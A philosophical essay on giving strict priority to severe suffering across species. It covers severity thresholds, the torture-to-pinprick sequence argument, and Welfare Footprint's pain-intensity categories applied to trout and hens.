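A better option is to break ties only when one outcome is better for every subject, and otherwise to rank neither outcome above the other. Then A ties with B, and B ties with C, although C is better than A. Economists call such rankings *quasi-transitive*, because "better than" is still transitive even though "ties with" isn't. List's note covers these rankings too. This option suits the two-step rule fairly well, because it leaves most comparisons between moderate interests open. A tie here means only that the rule doesn't rank the two outcomes, not that they are exactly equal.

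### What brings finer comparison back

The headcount rule ignores how far below the line anyone is. Suppose a vet can raise either one dog's welfare from −100 to −1 or another's from −1 to 1. The rule favours helping the second dog, even if doing so would make the first dog's pain ten times worse. People who want to prevent the worst suffering first can hardly accept this.

One remedy is to add up how far each subject falls below the line, as in the version of sufficientarianism that Adler and colleagues study. This again requires comparing levels and units of welfare, though only for severe suffering. If trout and people are both below the line, the foundation still has to ask how many units of trout agony equal one unit of human agony.

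Using several lines is less demanding. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a proposal by Bennett and Hatzimasoura, who treat depth as an average of headcounts at different poverty lines. For suffering, we might draw one line where pain becomes severe and a lower one where a subject can attend to nothing else. Suppose one option leaves ten trout below the upper line only, and another leaves six hens below both lines. The second option is better by a plain headcount, since it leaves six subjects in severe pain rather than ten. If we count each subject once for every line it is below, the first option scores 10 and the second scores 12, so the first is better.

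We can get this result without measuring how much worse the hens' pain is. But each new line requires another level comparison between trout and hens, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the lower line. If being below it adds only half as much as being below the upper line, the hens' score falls from 12 to 9 and the second option wins again.

Duration matters too. Suppose severe suffering would last four minutes for each suffocating trout and ten hours for each patient with a kidney stone, and the foundation can either stun 20,000 trout or treat 200 patients. The trout come first if we count subjects, since they outnumber the patients by a hundred to one, but the patients come first if we count minutes below the line, because they would endure 120,000 in total and the trout 80,000.

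Counting minutes requires no new comparison between species, unless a minute can feel longer to one animal than to another. But it assumes that ten minutes of agony for one subject are as bad as one minute for each of ten subjects. Someone who thinks pain becomes harder to bear the longer it lasts would reject this assumption and then have to say how quickly pain gets worse in trout and in people.

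When both options involve severe suffering, the foundation will also want to know whose suffering is worse. Suppose one option leaves a trout at −2 and a person at 5, while another leaves the trout at 5 and the person at −3. One individual suffers severely under either option. A foundation that wants to spare whoever would be worst off should choose the first option, because −2 is better than −3. If we triple the trout's numbers, the trout is at −6 in the first option, and the foundation should choose the second. The shared line at zero isn't enough to determine which set of numbers is right.

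Choices between preventing severe suffering in one kind of mind and preventing it in another may be common, because there is a great deal of severe suffering in the world and money spent on preventing it in one kind could often prevent it in the other. The rule reduces the need for comparison most when severe suffering competes only with moderate interests.

### Three ways to fix the line

The headcount rule needs a single threshold for extreme suffering that means the same thing for every mind. There are at least three ways to define it, two of which seem to require no comparison between minds.

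An *own-scale line* depends on each mind's own range of experience. It might mark off the lowest fifth of that range. Suppose a trout's states run from −4 to 4 and it is at −3 when it suffocates. Its position in its range is (−3 + 4)/8 = 0.125, which is below 0.2, so the trout suffers severely. If we multiply all the trout's numbers by 50 or add 7 to them, its position is still 0.125.

Some voting and welfare rules use the same method. Under "relative utilitarianism", which Baccelli discusses, each subject's worst available option counts as 0 and their best as 1, and the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum. A severity line should use the states a mind is capable of instead of the available options. Otherwise, adding a worse option for the trout could lift its suffocation above the line without making it hurt less. Baccelli argues that relative utilitarianism still compares welfare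 between subjects, although it appears not to. It compares ratios of differences in welfare, which don't depend on the units we choose for each subject.

So an own-scale line does compare minds, but it may compare the wrong thing. A creature's worst possible experience might be a faint itch. When it itches, it is at the bottom of its range, and so is a person under the worst torture. Under the headcount rule, sparing two of these creatures an itch would take precedence over sparing one person the torture.

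A faint itch may be terrible for a creature whose mind contains nothing else. But anyone who defends an own-scale line this way is making a claim about how bad the itch feels, and the line was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

The line also gives strange results within a single life. Suppose a woman has a kidney stone, and a drug makes her capable of pain ten times worse than any she could feel before, without changing how the stone feels. Her position in her range would rise, perhaps enough to put her above the line. Yet her pain does not seem any less urgent because she could now feel something worse.

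A second kind of line counts a state as severe if the subject would not accept it for any reward. We need only the subject's own preferences to apply this test, and it often gives a better answer than the own-scale line. The itching creature would presumably put up with its itch for enough food, so the itch would not be severe.

But a subject can refuse every reward for reasons that have little to do with suffering. An insect might never cross a warm strip, however much sugar lies on the other side, because it withdraws by reflex or can't represent a reward it has yet to reach. If it feels slight discomfort, the test puts that discomfort in the same category as human agony. The test can also miss agony. A mother who would accept any pain to save her child has no states below the line, though she can suffer as badly as anyone. Counting only rewards to the subject herself would solve the mother's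 case but not the insect's.

A *human-anchored line* is set at a level of suffering we know from humans, such as the pain of a burns patient who can think of nothing else. This line has a clear moral meaning, because everything below it is at least as bad as something we already have strong reasons to prevent. But to apply it to a trout, we have to ask whether the trout's suffocation is at least as bad as the patient's pain. That is a level comparison between two kinds of mind, and the foundation's advisers disagree about it.

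Evidence alone may not settle how welfare compares across minds. In *Are interpersonal comparisons of utility indeterminate?*, List (2003) compares judging another person's welfare to translating an unknown language. He argues that even the strongest evidence is compatible with more than one set of comparisons, though we can have non-arbitrary reasons for choosing among them. If this is true of comparisons between people, who can describe their pain to each other, it will be at least as true of comparisons between people and trout.

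These lines pose a dilemma for anyone who hoped to avoid comparing minds. The own-scale line and the refusal test can put a slight mind's worst state in the same category as human agony. The human-anchored line avoids this, but it requires comparing levels of suffering across species.

The human-anchored line seems the best of the three. The arguments for giving priority to extreme suffering appeal to torture and to pain that people find unbearable, and they are unconvincing if "severe" can mean a faint itch. The other two tests can still provide evidence. If an animal gives up everything else it wants in order to escape a pain, that is some reason to think the pain is bad by any standard.

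To apply this line, one only has to judge whether each kind of suffering in each kind of mind falls below it, without assigning the suffering a number. One can be confident that a dog with a crushed paw is below the line and that a dog waiting for its dinner is not, without knowing how to convert units of dog suffering into human ones. The answer will be less clear for a trout, and for any state close to the line, since the line itself is vague.

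### Several scales instead of one

Mogensen's argument for strict priority puts all lives on one ordered scale. This implies that for any trout life and any human life, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Someone who doubts this could give each species its own scale, with its own zero, and leave levels on different scales unordered. The following argument, which is not Mogensen's own, extends his to that case.

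Suppose the torture premise compares trout only with trout, so that some number *m* of tortured trout lives (*t*) is worse than any number of barely bad trout lives (*b*). According to the outweighing premise, adding enough barely bad trout lives to any population makes it worse, whatever good human lives are added with them.

The version of the proof that doesn't assume completeness still works with these premises, so no amount of human happiness makes up for *m* tortured trout lives. None of its steps requires a trout's welfare level and a person's to be on the same scale.

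The outweighing premise now contains the comparison between species, and that premise doesn't follow from the same premise about human lives alone. One counterexample is a ranking that compares human lives first and uses trout lives only to break ties. Within each species, it favours the population with fewer tortured lives or, if those numbers are equal, the one with more total welfare. This ranking is complete, transitive and separable, and it satisfies both premises within each species. But it implies that adding one happy person makes an outcome better, however many tortured trout are added with her. The ranking is unattractive but consistent, so the premises about each species can't rule it out on their own.

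Even with the cross-species outweighing premise, the proof doesn't show that a trout's severe suffering outranks a person's lesser suffering. It only concerns whether good human lives can make up for tortured trout lives. Consider a ranking that compares populations by these features in order, using each one only if all the earlier ones are tied:

1. the number of tortured human lives;
2. the total badness of all other bad human lives;
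3. the number of tortured trout lives;
4. the total value of good human lives and all other trout lives, at any exchange rate.

This ranking satisfies every premise of the proof. No amount of human happiness, which ranks fourth, can make up for a tortured trout life, which ranks third. But one barely bad human life, which ranks second, is worse than any number of tortured trout lives. If the same ranking applied to moments instead of whole lives, the foundation should relieve the back pain and let the trout suffocate, although it should not let them suffocate for the sake of a concert for happy people.

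A further premise would close this gap. Let *h* be a barely bad human life, and suppose that some number *k* of barely bad trout lives is at least as bad as *h*. We don't have to know what *k* is. Then:

1. *nh* ≽ *nkb*, for any *n* (by the new premise, separability and transitivity)
2. *nkb* ≻ *mt* (the torture premise for trout)
3. *nh* ≻ *mt* (by transitivity, from lines 1 and 2)

Line 3 holds for every *n*, so *m* tortured trout lives are worse than any number of barely bad human lives. The new premise also lets us derive the cross-species outweighing premise from the outweighing premise about human lives, since we can replace the barely bad human lives with enough barely bad trout lives.

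Whether someone can accept the new premise depends on why she thinks moderate welfare is hard to compare. If she thinks an exchange rate exists but lies between one thousandth and five, a few thousand barely bad trout lives should be enough to match one barely bad human life. If she thinks mild troubles in trout and people are incomparable in any numbers, no *k* will work, and she has to reject the premise. People who hold this second view have the strongest reason to want a rule that avoids exchange rates, but they can't use this argument for it.

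The torture premise also becomes less plausible when applied to one species at a time. It is compelling for people because a life of unrelieved agony is so much worse than a life that just fails to be worth living. For the creature whose worst experience is a faint itch, a "tortured" life would be one of constant itching, and a barely bad life might have slightly less. It isn't plausible that ten billion lives of constant itching are worse than any number of lives with slightly less itching. Before accepting the premise for trout, we would need to believe that a trout's life can be terrible by something like a human standard, which is again a level comparison.

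## Where the line for severe suffering falls

A severity line based on human pain has to fall somewhere between a pinprick and the worst torture. Between them are many levels of pain, each only slightly worse than the one before. Critics of strict priority argue that wherever we draw the line, strict priority gives far too much weight to a very small difference in pain.

### From torture to a pinprick

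Suppose welfare at a moment runs from −100 for the worst torture to −1 for a pinprick, and every pain lasts one minute. It seems worse for ten people to be at −99 than for one person to be at −100, because each of the ten suffers almost as badly and there are ten times as many of them. By the same reasoning, it is worse still for a hundred people to be at −98.

| Step | People | Welfare of each |
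|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −100 |
| 1 | 10 | −99 |
| 2 | 100 | −98 |
| … | … | … |
| 99 | 10<sup>99</sup> | −1 |

If every row is worse than the one above it, then by transitivity 10<sup>99</sup> pinpricks are worse than a minute of torture. Strict priority implies that no number of pinpricks is worse than the torture, so its defenders have to deny that every row is worse than the one above it or reject transitivity. Larry Temkin, Alastair Norcross and Stuart Rachels published early versions of this *sequence argument* in the 1990s.

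A supporter of practical lexicality can accept the conclusion, since 10<sup>99</sup> pinpricks will never occur. But that number comes from multiplying the sufferers by ten at each step. If doubling them is enough, fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> pinpricks are worse than the torture.

In another version, one person burns at 500 degrees Celsius for a day, then at 490 degrees for ten days, then at 480 for a hundred, and so on down to 50 degrees for 10<sup>45</sup> days. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, objects that temperature is a poor guide to experience. Anyone who stayed at 50 degrees long enough would be in agony, so the last stage involves much more than mild discomfort. The version with separate people avoids this objection, because nobody in the last row feels more than one pinprick.

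### What has to break

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, worked out what happens between neighbouring items in such a sequence. They write about goods, but Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, restates their two main definitions for bads:

- X is *strongly inferior* to Y if a single X is worse than any number of Ys.
- X is *weakly inferior* to Y if some number of Xs is worse than any number of Ys.

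Mogensen's torture premise, for example, says that tortured lives are weakly inferior to barely bad ones.

Given completeness and transitivity, if torture is weakly inferior to pinpricks, then some pain in the sequence is weakly inferior to the next milder one. Suppose the sequence is torture, migraines and pinpricks, and five cases of torture are worse than any number of pinpricks. If the five cases are also worse than any number of migraines, torture is weakly inferior to migraines. If they aren't, then some number of migraines, say a thousand, is at least as bad as the five cases of torture. Those thousand migraines must then be worse than any number of pinpricks, so migraines are weakly inferior to pinpricks. In a longer sequence, we can repeat this reasoning on the weakly inferior pain and the milder one it is compared with, until the two are neighbours.

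Strong inferiority is different. A single torture can be worse than any number of pinpricks even if no pain in the sequence is strongly inferior to the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show this with three goods worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further instance of a good adds half as much as the one before. Here is the same example with pains:

| Pain | One instance | Three instances | Limit for any number |
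|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |

One A is worse than any number of Cs, because the total badness of the Cs never reaches 4. But three Bs are worse than one A, and three Cs are worse than one B. The weak breaks remain, since two As have a badness of 7.5 and the total badness of any number of Bs stays below 6.

The example works only because the badness of a pain depends on how many similar pains there are. Three Cs are worse than one B, yet replacing each of three Bs with three Cs lowers the total badness from 5.25 to just under 4. This violates *Independence*, which implies that replacing part of a whole with something at least as bad never makes the whole less bad.

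*Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato 2026) proves that this one-way condition is enough to remove the difference between the two kinds of break. Karsten Klint Jensen had proved this earlier from a stronger condition. Under this weaker condition, if some number of tortures is worse than any number of pinpricks, then a single torture is too, and somewhere in the sequence one instance of a pain is worse than any number of instances of the next.

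For populations, separability implies Cato's condition. Mogensen's proof assumes separability, so anyone who relies on the proof must also accept a sharp break if completeness holds.

Rejecting completeness weakens the result but does not remove it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if there is a number of tortures that no number of pinpricks is worse than, then the same is true of two neighbouring pains on the scale between them. Someone who says that torture and a vast number of pinpricks are incomparable must therefore make a similar claim about two pains that are almost alike.

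Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow that superiority may sometimes hold between things that differ only slightly in value. They find this easier to believe of perfectionist goods than of pleasures that differ only a little in intensity. That counts against strict priority, because the steps from torture to a pinprick are steps in intensity.

### Accepting a sharp break

Some philosophers think puzzles like this show that "better than" is not transitive. Klocksiem (2016), in *How to accept the transitivity of better than*, keeps transitivity and defends a model in which lexical priority begins at a threshold of intensity. If the threshold is at −60, one person's minute of pain at −61 is worse than the combined minutes of any number of people at −60. The ordered pairs described earlier show that this ranking is consistent.

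This reply requires rejecting the step from −61 to −60, which seemed as plausible as any other. A hospital would have to leave a billion patients at −60 for a year rather than leave one at −61 for a minute, even if no patient could tell the two pains apart.

A sharp break would be easier to accept if pain came in a few distinct kinds. Some people suggest that the nervous system sorts signals into grades of urgency, and that no amount of one grade adds up to the next. But on this view, if someone holds a hand in hot water while the temperature rises, at some point a thousandth of a degree must make the pain incomparably worse. People's preferences probably wouldn't reveal such a point. Even if the brain did switch abruptly between states, we would still need a reason to think that the switch matters so much morally.

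The best such reason may be that some suffering is unbearable, meaning that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Vinding points out that this explains why the line has no fixed temperature, since the same burn may be bearable for one person but not another, or for a minute but not an hour. He also accepts that unbearableness probably comes in degrees. We may still be able to tell perfectly bearable pain from completely unbearable pain, but the sequence argument is about the cases in between.

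Another suggestion is that the happiness needed to offset a pain grows without limit as the pain approaches the line. Offsetting an hour at −59 might take a thousand hours of bliss, and an hour at −59.9 a million, while no amount would offset an hour below −60. The bliss required then rises to infinity without a sudden jump, but there is still a sharp break between the pains themselves. Enough bliss would offset the pain of a billion people at −59.9, but the same amount would not offset the pain of one person below the line. By separability and transitivity, the one person's pain is worse than the billion people's, and the same holds for any larger number of people.

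### Avoiding a sharp break

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding suggests that three seconds of torment might be worse than any amount of toe-stubbing, although one second is not. He considers this sequence:

1. one second of toe-stubbing
2. one second of torment
3. two seconds of torment
4. three seconds of torment

Enough instances of any item in the sequence are worse than one instance of the next, but no number of stubbed toes is worse than one instance of the last. So the sequence argument fails here, even though each of its steps is true.

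The reply is most plausible when the three seconds belong to one person. Vinding also imagines three torture methods that are each bearable for a while but unbearable together. An experience can easily be worse than the sum of its parts, so it isn't surprising that Independence fails within a single mind.

Giving up Independence is a bigger problem when the suffering is spread across separate people. Suppose each headache in the world is a millionth less bad than the one before. All headaches together are then never more than a million times as bad as the first, so something else could be worse than any number of them. But after ten million headaches, the next one is only about 1/22,000 as bad as the first. Humanity passed that number long ago, so on this view the Egyptology problem arises again, and a headache today hardly matters because of how many came before it, regardless of how it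 feels.

Vinding's reply also leaves a weak break. If we add all the pains between toe-stubbing and torment to his sequence, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's result still implies that, for some pair of adjacent pains, enough of the worse one is worse than any amount of the milder one. For example, it might take a million people at −61 to be worse than any number at −60. This is less drastic than if one person were enough, but it is still hard to see why no number of people at −60 could be worse.

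Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, instead questions the argument's logic. In many-valued logic, a sentence can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. "He is bald" might become slightly truer with each hair a man loses. Similarly, it might be true only to degree 0.98 that having enough people at −60 is at least as bad as having one person at −61.

The conclusion then depends on which form of transitivity we use. On one form, a conclusion is at least as true as the less true of the two comparisons it follows from. If all 99 steps are true to degree 0.98, it is at least 0.98 true that enough pinpricks are as bad as torture. On a weaker form, the shortfalls from full truth add up. The minimum degree of truth is 0.96 after two steps, 0.94 after three, and zero after fifty. So even if every step is almost entirely true, it could be entirely false that enough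 pinpricks are as bad as torture.

Knutsson proves that several strong forms of transitivity make the sequence argument valid, while weaker ones do not. He tentatively finds nearly all of these stronger forms problematic, but says that a few might be acceptable. His reply requires giving up ordinary two-valued logic as well as the stronger forms of transitivity. He also leaves open what it means for "this is worse than that" to be 0.98 true, which a foundation would want to know when using such a comparison to decide whether or not to fund a programme.

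### An interval of lines

If the severity line is vague, we might replace it with an interval of thresholds, as one version of sufficientarianism does. On this view, one outcome is better than another if and only if, for every threshold in the interval, it has fewer subjects below that threshold.

Suppose any severity line from −60 to −40 is reasonable, and the foundation can somehow place trout and hens on this human scale. It has three options, and apart from the animals listed, everyone is doing well:

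| Option | Subjects below −40 | Subjects below −60 |
|---|---|---|
| A: two trout at −50 | 2 | 0 |
| B: one hen at −80 | 1 | 1 |
| C: three hens at −80 | 3 | 3 |

A and B are both better than C wherever the line falls in the interval. But B is better than A if the line is at −40, and A is better than B if it is at −60, so A and B are incomparable. They aren't equally good, because raising both trout to −49 would improve A slightly without making it better than B.

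The interval also limits the sacrifices that the rule can require of those who are well off. With a single line at −60, the headcount rule favours raising one subject from −61 to −59 even if another falls from bliss to −59. With the interval, the two outcomes are incomparable, because the change raises the number of subjects below a line at −40 from one to two. If both subjects ended up at −39 instead, the change would be an improvement at every line. Severe suffering therefore keeps its absolute priority when relief takes the sufferer across the whole interval.

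This gives a reasonable answer to the sequence argument. One person at −80 is still worse than any number at −30. One person at −55 is incomparable with a billion at −54, because some lines in the interval fall between the two levels and make the one person worse, while others put both levels on the same side and make the billion worse. So at no point in the sequence is one person's pain worse than any number of slightly milder pains. Accepting this answer means giving up the judgement that the billion are clearly worse, which many people will be reluctant to do.

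The principle as stated is also too restrictive. If a vet could raise one trout from −50 to 0 without making anyone worse off, the headcount at −60 would be zero either way, so the change would not count as an improvement. A better principle would require that the number of subjects below each line not rise, and that it fall for at least one line. The trout's relief would then count, and A and B would still be incomparable.

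The ends of the interval also have to be set somewhere. One person at −61 is worse than any number of people at −40 but incomparable with a large number at −41. This seems a smaller problem than the one a single sharp line creates, because the verdict changes from "worse" to "incomparable" rather than reversing. A wider interval is easier to defend but leaves more outcomes incomparable.

### High lines and low lines

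Strict priority has trouble with both high and low standards of severity. Suppose only pain below −95 is severe. Preventing one minute at −96 for one person then takes priority over preventing a lifetime at −94 for a billion people. Strict priority would also require us to shorten seventy years of the worst torture by one hour, even if doing so made a trillion people spend their whole lives in pain just short of the line. Giving heavy weight to near-severe pain in step two wouldn't help, because step two only breaks ties.

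If the line were at −10 instead, a bad earache would count as severe. Almost everyone suffers that much at times, and almost any large policy changes how often they do, so moderate interests would hardly ever affect a decision. The view would be close to negative utilitarianism, and Ord's objection about trades that benefit everyone would apply to dental treatment and marathons as well as to ten minutes of agony.

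The position of the line also affects how much comparison the rule avoids. With the suffocating trout at −80 and the people with back pain at −30, the rule settles the choice without an exchange rate only if the line falls between the two.

Wanting an answer is not a good reason to put the line there. The cases that motivate strict priority, such as torture and unbearable pain, support a high line, but the objection about near-severe suffering is also strongest when the line is high. That objection is weaker against weighted priority, because pain at −94 can count for nearly as much as pain at −96, and a billion people at −94 will outweigh one person at −96.

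### A bad moment in a short life

The line also depends on whether we judge severity by the moment or over a whole life. Suppose a larva lives for a day and feels nothing except for ten minutes at −80 while a beetle eats it. Suppose the man from the earlier example, who feels slightly low for eighty years, is at −5 throughout. If we add up welfare over every hour of each life, the larva's total is about −13 and the man's is about −3.5 million.

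| Subject | Worst moment | Whole life | Severe by moments (line at −60)? | Severe by lives (line at −1 million)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larva | −80 | −13 | Yes | No |
| Man | −5 | −3.5 million | No | Yes |

Under strict priority for lives, adding more larvae never changes the verdict in the man's favour, since no larva's life falls below the line.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that superiority can arise when moments combine into a life, when lives combine into a population, or at both stages. Someone could think that enough mild pain makes a person's life worse than an hour of agony would, but that no number of mildly bad lives is worse than ten billion tortured ones. She would then have no reason to put the larva's agony in step one. If she instead places the break between moments, agony has priority no matter how short or simple the life that contains it.

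Drawing the line in terms of lives doesn't avoid the sequence argument. We can start with a life of eighty years in agony and shorten the agony a day at a time, adding many more lives at each step, until each life contains only a few minutes of it. The line has to fall somewhere in that sequence too.

A line could also require suffering to last a certain time. According to Vinding, Mayerfeld gives lexical priority to extreme suffering of both a certain intensity and a certain duration. If the suffering must last a full day, a larva that lives for a day can hardly qualify. If a few seconds are enough, very numerous animals may take up most of the priority in step one. Suppose a burns patient is in agony for ten hours a day over a month, or 300 hours in total. Suppose also that a cod's million young each die after ten seconds of agony, if they can feel agony at all, which adds up to about 2,800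 hours. Adding up severe moments puts the young cod first, while requiring an unbroken hour puts the patient first. If the line applies to whole lives, and the patient's life is otherwise good, neither she nor the cod has any priority.

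## Recognising severe suffering in animals and AI systems

Applying a human-anchored line means judging whether a particular hen or trout is suffering at least as badly as, say, a burns patient. Severe suffering doesn't always show, even in people. Someone with severe depression may go to work and chat with colleagues without anybody noticing. Patients under general anaesthesia often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, and if the anaesthetic is too weak, a patient can lie still while awake and in pain. Anaesthetists can test for this by tightening a cuff around one arm before giving the paralysing drug, so that the hand can still move, and then asking the patient to squeeze. Some patients do, and a few signal that they are in pain, though hardly any remember it later.

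Animals can't describe their pain, and prey species are less likely than others to show it. Human observers also sympathise more with some species than with others. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* cites evidence that people prefer fur to scales, and animals with two or four limbs to those with six or more. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how many chickens are worth as much as one human, the median answer was 500, but a repeat with 263 people gave a median of 25. These findings are about how much people value animals, but the same sympathies could easily affect how badly people think a gasping trout suffers.

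### Four categories of pain

The Welfare Footprint Framework, which the biologists Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim developed, tries to replace such impressions with explicit criteria. It uses "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and boredom. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* defines four levels, with indicators for each:

| Category | Attention to the pain | Behaviour | Pain relief |
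|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | The animal can ignore it most of the time | Routine, play and social life continue | Drugs should make no difference |
| Hurtful | The animal can ignore it for a while if distracted | It still eats and forages, but stops playing | Ordinary doses work |
| Disabling | The animal can ignore it only very briefly | Pain takes priority over most other activity | It needs higher doses or stronger drugs |
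| Excruciating | The animal can attend to nothing else | It gives up anything for relief, including its own safety | It may need anaesthesia |

Excruciating pain, such as Welfare Footprint's example of scalding, is normally intolerable for more than a few seconds. It is close to the unbearable suffering that motivates strict priority. Whether Disabling pain also counts as severe depends on where the threshold for severity is set.

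An animal's pain usually changes over time, so the framework divides each episode into segments. In *Cumulative Pain*, Alonso and Schuck-Paim apply this to a laying hen with a broken keel, the ridge of bone that anchors the wing muscles. They judge that the pain is most likely Disabling for the first half-hour to two hours, because the nerve endings that detect damage are extremely similar in birds and mammals, and a fresh fracture prevents most activities. Inflammation then lasts four to seven days. Their evidence for this stage comes partly from a study of pigeons after thigh-bone surgery. Pigeons given no painkillers perched less for two days, and rested more and explored less for all four days of the study. The bone takes another two to twelve weeks to heal, while the pain gradually subsides.

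The evidence rarely points to a single pain category, so each category is assigned a probability. If an hour-long segment has a 70% chance of being Disabling and a 30% chance of being Hurtful, it adds 42 minutes to the Disabling total and 18 to the Hurtful total. A reported 42 minutes of Disabling pain may therefore mean a 70% chance of an hour of it.

*Quantifying the welfare impact of air asphyxia in rainbow trout slaughter* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Pereira, 2025) also applies the method to trout suffocating in air. It estimates 10 minutes of "moderate to intense" pain per fish, with a range of 1.9 to 21.7 minutes (also reported in *Unexpected global response to WFF study on trout slaughter*). That phrase covers Hurtful, Disabling and Excruciating pain together, so some of the 10 minutes may not be severe.

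*Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare*, a review, reports an analysis based on seven lines of evidence, which concluded that fish are probably in Disabling or Excruciating states in their first moments out of water. Most species struggle to escape from air and avoid places where they have been exposed to it before. Air exposure is also dangerous. In one experiment, 88% of trout survived the twelve hours after exhausting exercise, but only 62% did if they had also spent 30 seconds in air, and 28% if they had spent a minute. These survival figures are weaker evidence of pain than the escape attempts, because something can be dangerous without being painful, as when carbon monoxide kills a sleeping person.

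### Why the authors keep the categories separate

The method produces four totals, one for each category of pain. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton decline to combine them, which would require knowing how much worse each category is than the one below it. They imagine an animal that spends ten minutes in each category. If Excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as Disabling pain, the whole episode is as bad as 1.8 to 167 hours of Disabling pain. The ten minutes of Excruciating pain make up at least 90% of that total.

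Studies of people don't narrow the range much. In one study, patients rated pain after surgery or from cancer, and the researchers inferred that the worst category was 94 to 496 times as bad as the mildest. But they started counting at 1, and the mildest pain on the scale, "just noticeable", was a 2. Starting at 2, the same curves give ratios of about 19 for cancer pain and 63 for pain after surgery. The ratio also depends on how people are asked. In a study of chronic pain, severe pain was 6.5 times as bad as mild pain in a paper test, but only 1.7 times as bad in face-to-face interviews.

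One reader objected that the steps between these categories, like the steps in a rating out of 10, may not be equal. The authors also doubt that any of these patients were in Excruciating pain as the framework defines it, so the studies provide no direct evidence of how much worse that category is.

Separate totals suit the two-step rule, which doesn't need one combined number. It does need a line, as the authors' figures for chickens raised for meat show. When a slaughterhouse stuns birds with a current set low to protect the carcass, the average bird spends about 70 seconds in Excruciating pain and 156 in Disabling pain. Lameness in fast-growing breeds causes the average bird no Excruciating pain, but 193,068 seconds of Disabling pain, or about 54 hours. (These are midpoints of wide ranges, and the lameness figure leaves out knock-on effects such as infection and dehydration.)

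Schuck-Paim and colleagues calculate that Excruciating pain would have to be about 3,000 times as bad as Disabling pain to justify improving stunning before reducing lameness. Strict priority doesn't require this ratio. Better stunning comes first if only Excruciating pain counts as severe. If Disabling pain also counts, and we add up the time spent in both, lameness comes first, with 193,068 seconds compared with 226 for stunning.

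### A hen's worst pain and a person's

We could read the four categories as own-scale or as human-anchored. If they are own-scale, a shrimp is in Disabling pain whenever pain takes priority over most of its other activities, however faint that pain is. If they are human-anchored, "Disabling" means a fixed intensity set by human pain, which shrimps might be unable to feel.

A reader raised this ambiguity with the authors in a published exchange. The categories have behavioural definitions, but the authors seemed to treat them as fixed human intensities. If they are fixed, the reader pointed out, behaviour can't show that a shrimp is in Disabling pain unless we have independent reasons to think shrimps are capable of it. The authors acknowledged this tension and replied that behaviour is only a proxy, which they combine with evidence about nerves, drugs and evolution.

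The two meanings of "Excruciating" now have separate labels. Plain "Excruciating" refers to the top of a species' own scale, while "Excruciating(h)" refers to the human level. These definitions leave open whether the worst pain a shrimp can feel reaches Excruciating(h).

The published figures measure each animal's pain on its own species' scale, so ten minutes of Disabling pain in a trout may be much better or worse than ten minutes in a hen. To apply a threshold based on human experience, we also need to know each species' *affective ceiling*, the most intense feeling it can have.

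### Range and resolution

Alonso and Schuck-Paim distinguish two ways in which a capacity for pain can be limited. *Range* is how intense the pain can get. *Resolution* is how many levels of intensity the animal can tell apart. The two can vary independently:

| | Few levels | Many levels |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | Pain is always mild and only roughly graded | Pain is always mild but finely graded |
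| Wide range | Agony is possible, with few levels between it and no pain | Agony is possible, with many levels below it, as in humans |

An animal with a larger nervous system can probably distinguish more levels of pain, but its worst pain isn't necessarily worse. The philosopher Henry Shevlin describes two possibilities. The additional levels might fit within the existing range, or they might extend it. More complex animals would be capable of worse pain only in the second case.

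A wide range with few levels is the most worrying combination for the two-step rule. In an insect with such a pain system, every pain might be severe. Alonso and Schuck-Paim speculate that the earliest sentient animals more probably had a narrow range and few levels, because a weak signal can trigger a strong reaction and intense feeling may take a lot of biological resources to produce. If they are right, the welfare of simple animals that still have this narrow system never falls below a human-anchored line.

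We can learn more from experiments about resolution than about range. If a crab will accept a weak shock to stay in a good shell but leaves when the shock gets stronger, it can distinguish at least two levels. But the crab, like the trout choosing food, is only comparing states within its own welfare, so its choices don't show how intense either level is.

### A tool for estimating ceilings

The two authors have built the Interspecific Affect GPT to estimate a species' ceiling. It is a language model with detailed instructions and a set of reference documents. The user names a kind of animal and can challenge the reasoning at each step. The tool doesn't assign moral weights or rank species.

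It starts with a "sentience gate", which classifies the claim that the animal feels anything as plausible, contested or not coherent. It then reviews the evidence on behaviour, nerves, drugs, cognition and evolution, and must state what each piece bears on. Detecting damage and recoiling from it, for example, doesn't establish a capacity for intense pain. The tool next considers whether the nervous system could support an intense state involving the whole animal, and proposes a ceiling on the human-anchored scale. Three checks follow:

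- Would pain as bad as Disabling(h) or Excruciating(h) be worth its biological cost, given how the animal lives?
- Might the animal have intense feelings because it lacks the means to regulate them?
- Does the evidence conflict? If so, the tool should widen its estimate.

Finally, the tool argues against its own conclusion and names the experiment most likely to change it.

*When feeling is worth it* explains the reasoning behind the cost check. Intense pain can make an animal drop everything else when its life is in danger, and it can teach a long-lived animal to tell serious harms from minor ones. But it can also disrupt feeding, reproduction and immunity, especially if it lasts. An animal that lives briefly or has few ways of responding benefits less from intense pain, so it is less likely to evolve the capacity for it.

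A reader replied that evolution might tolerate suffering that is more intense than it needs to be. He imagined two creatures that differ only in how they feel when starving. One is in agony and the other in mild discomfort, but both put finding food before everything else. If the agony doesn't reduce the creature's fitness, natural selection won't remove it. Another reader suggested that intense pain might be a by-product of nerves that send stronger signals when there is more damage. The authors accept that both explanations are possible, but they doubt that extra intensity usually has no effect on fitness, because they think strong feelings involve the whole body. Nobody has measured how agony affects an animal's fitness compared with discomfort, so the check gives at best a weak reason to think that the maximum intensity of suffering is low.

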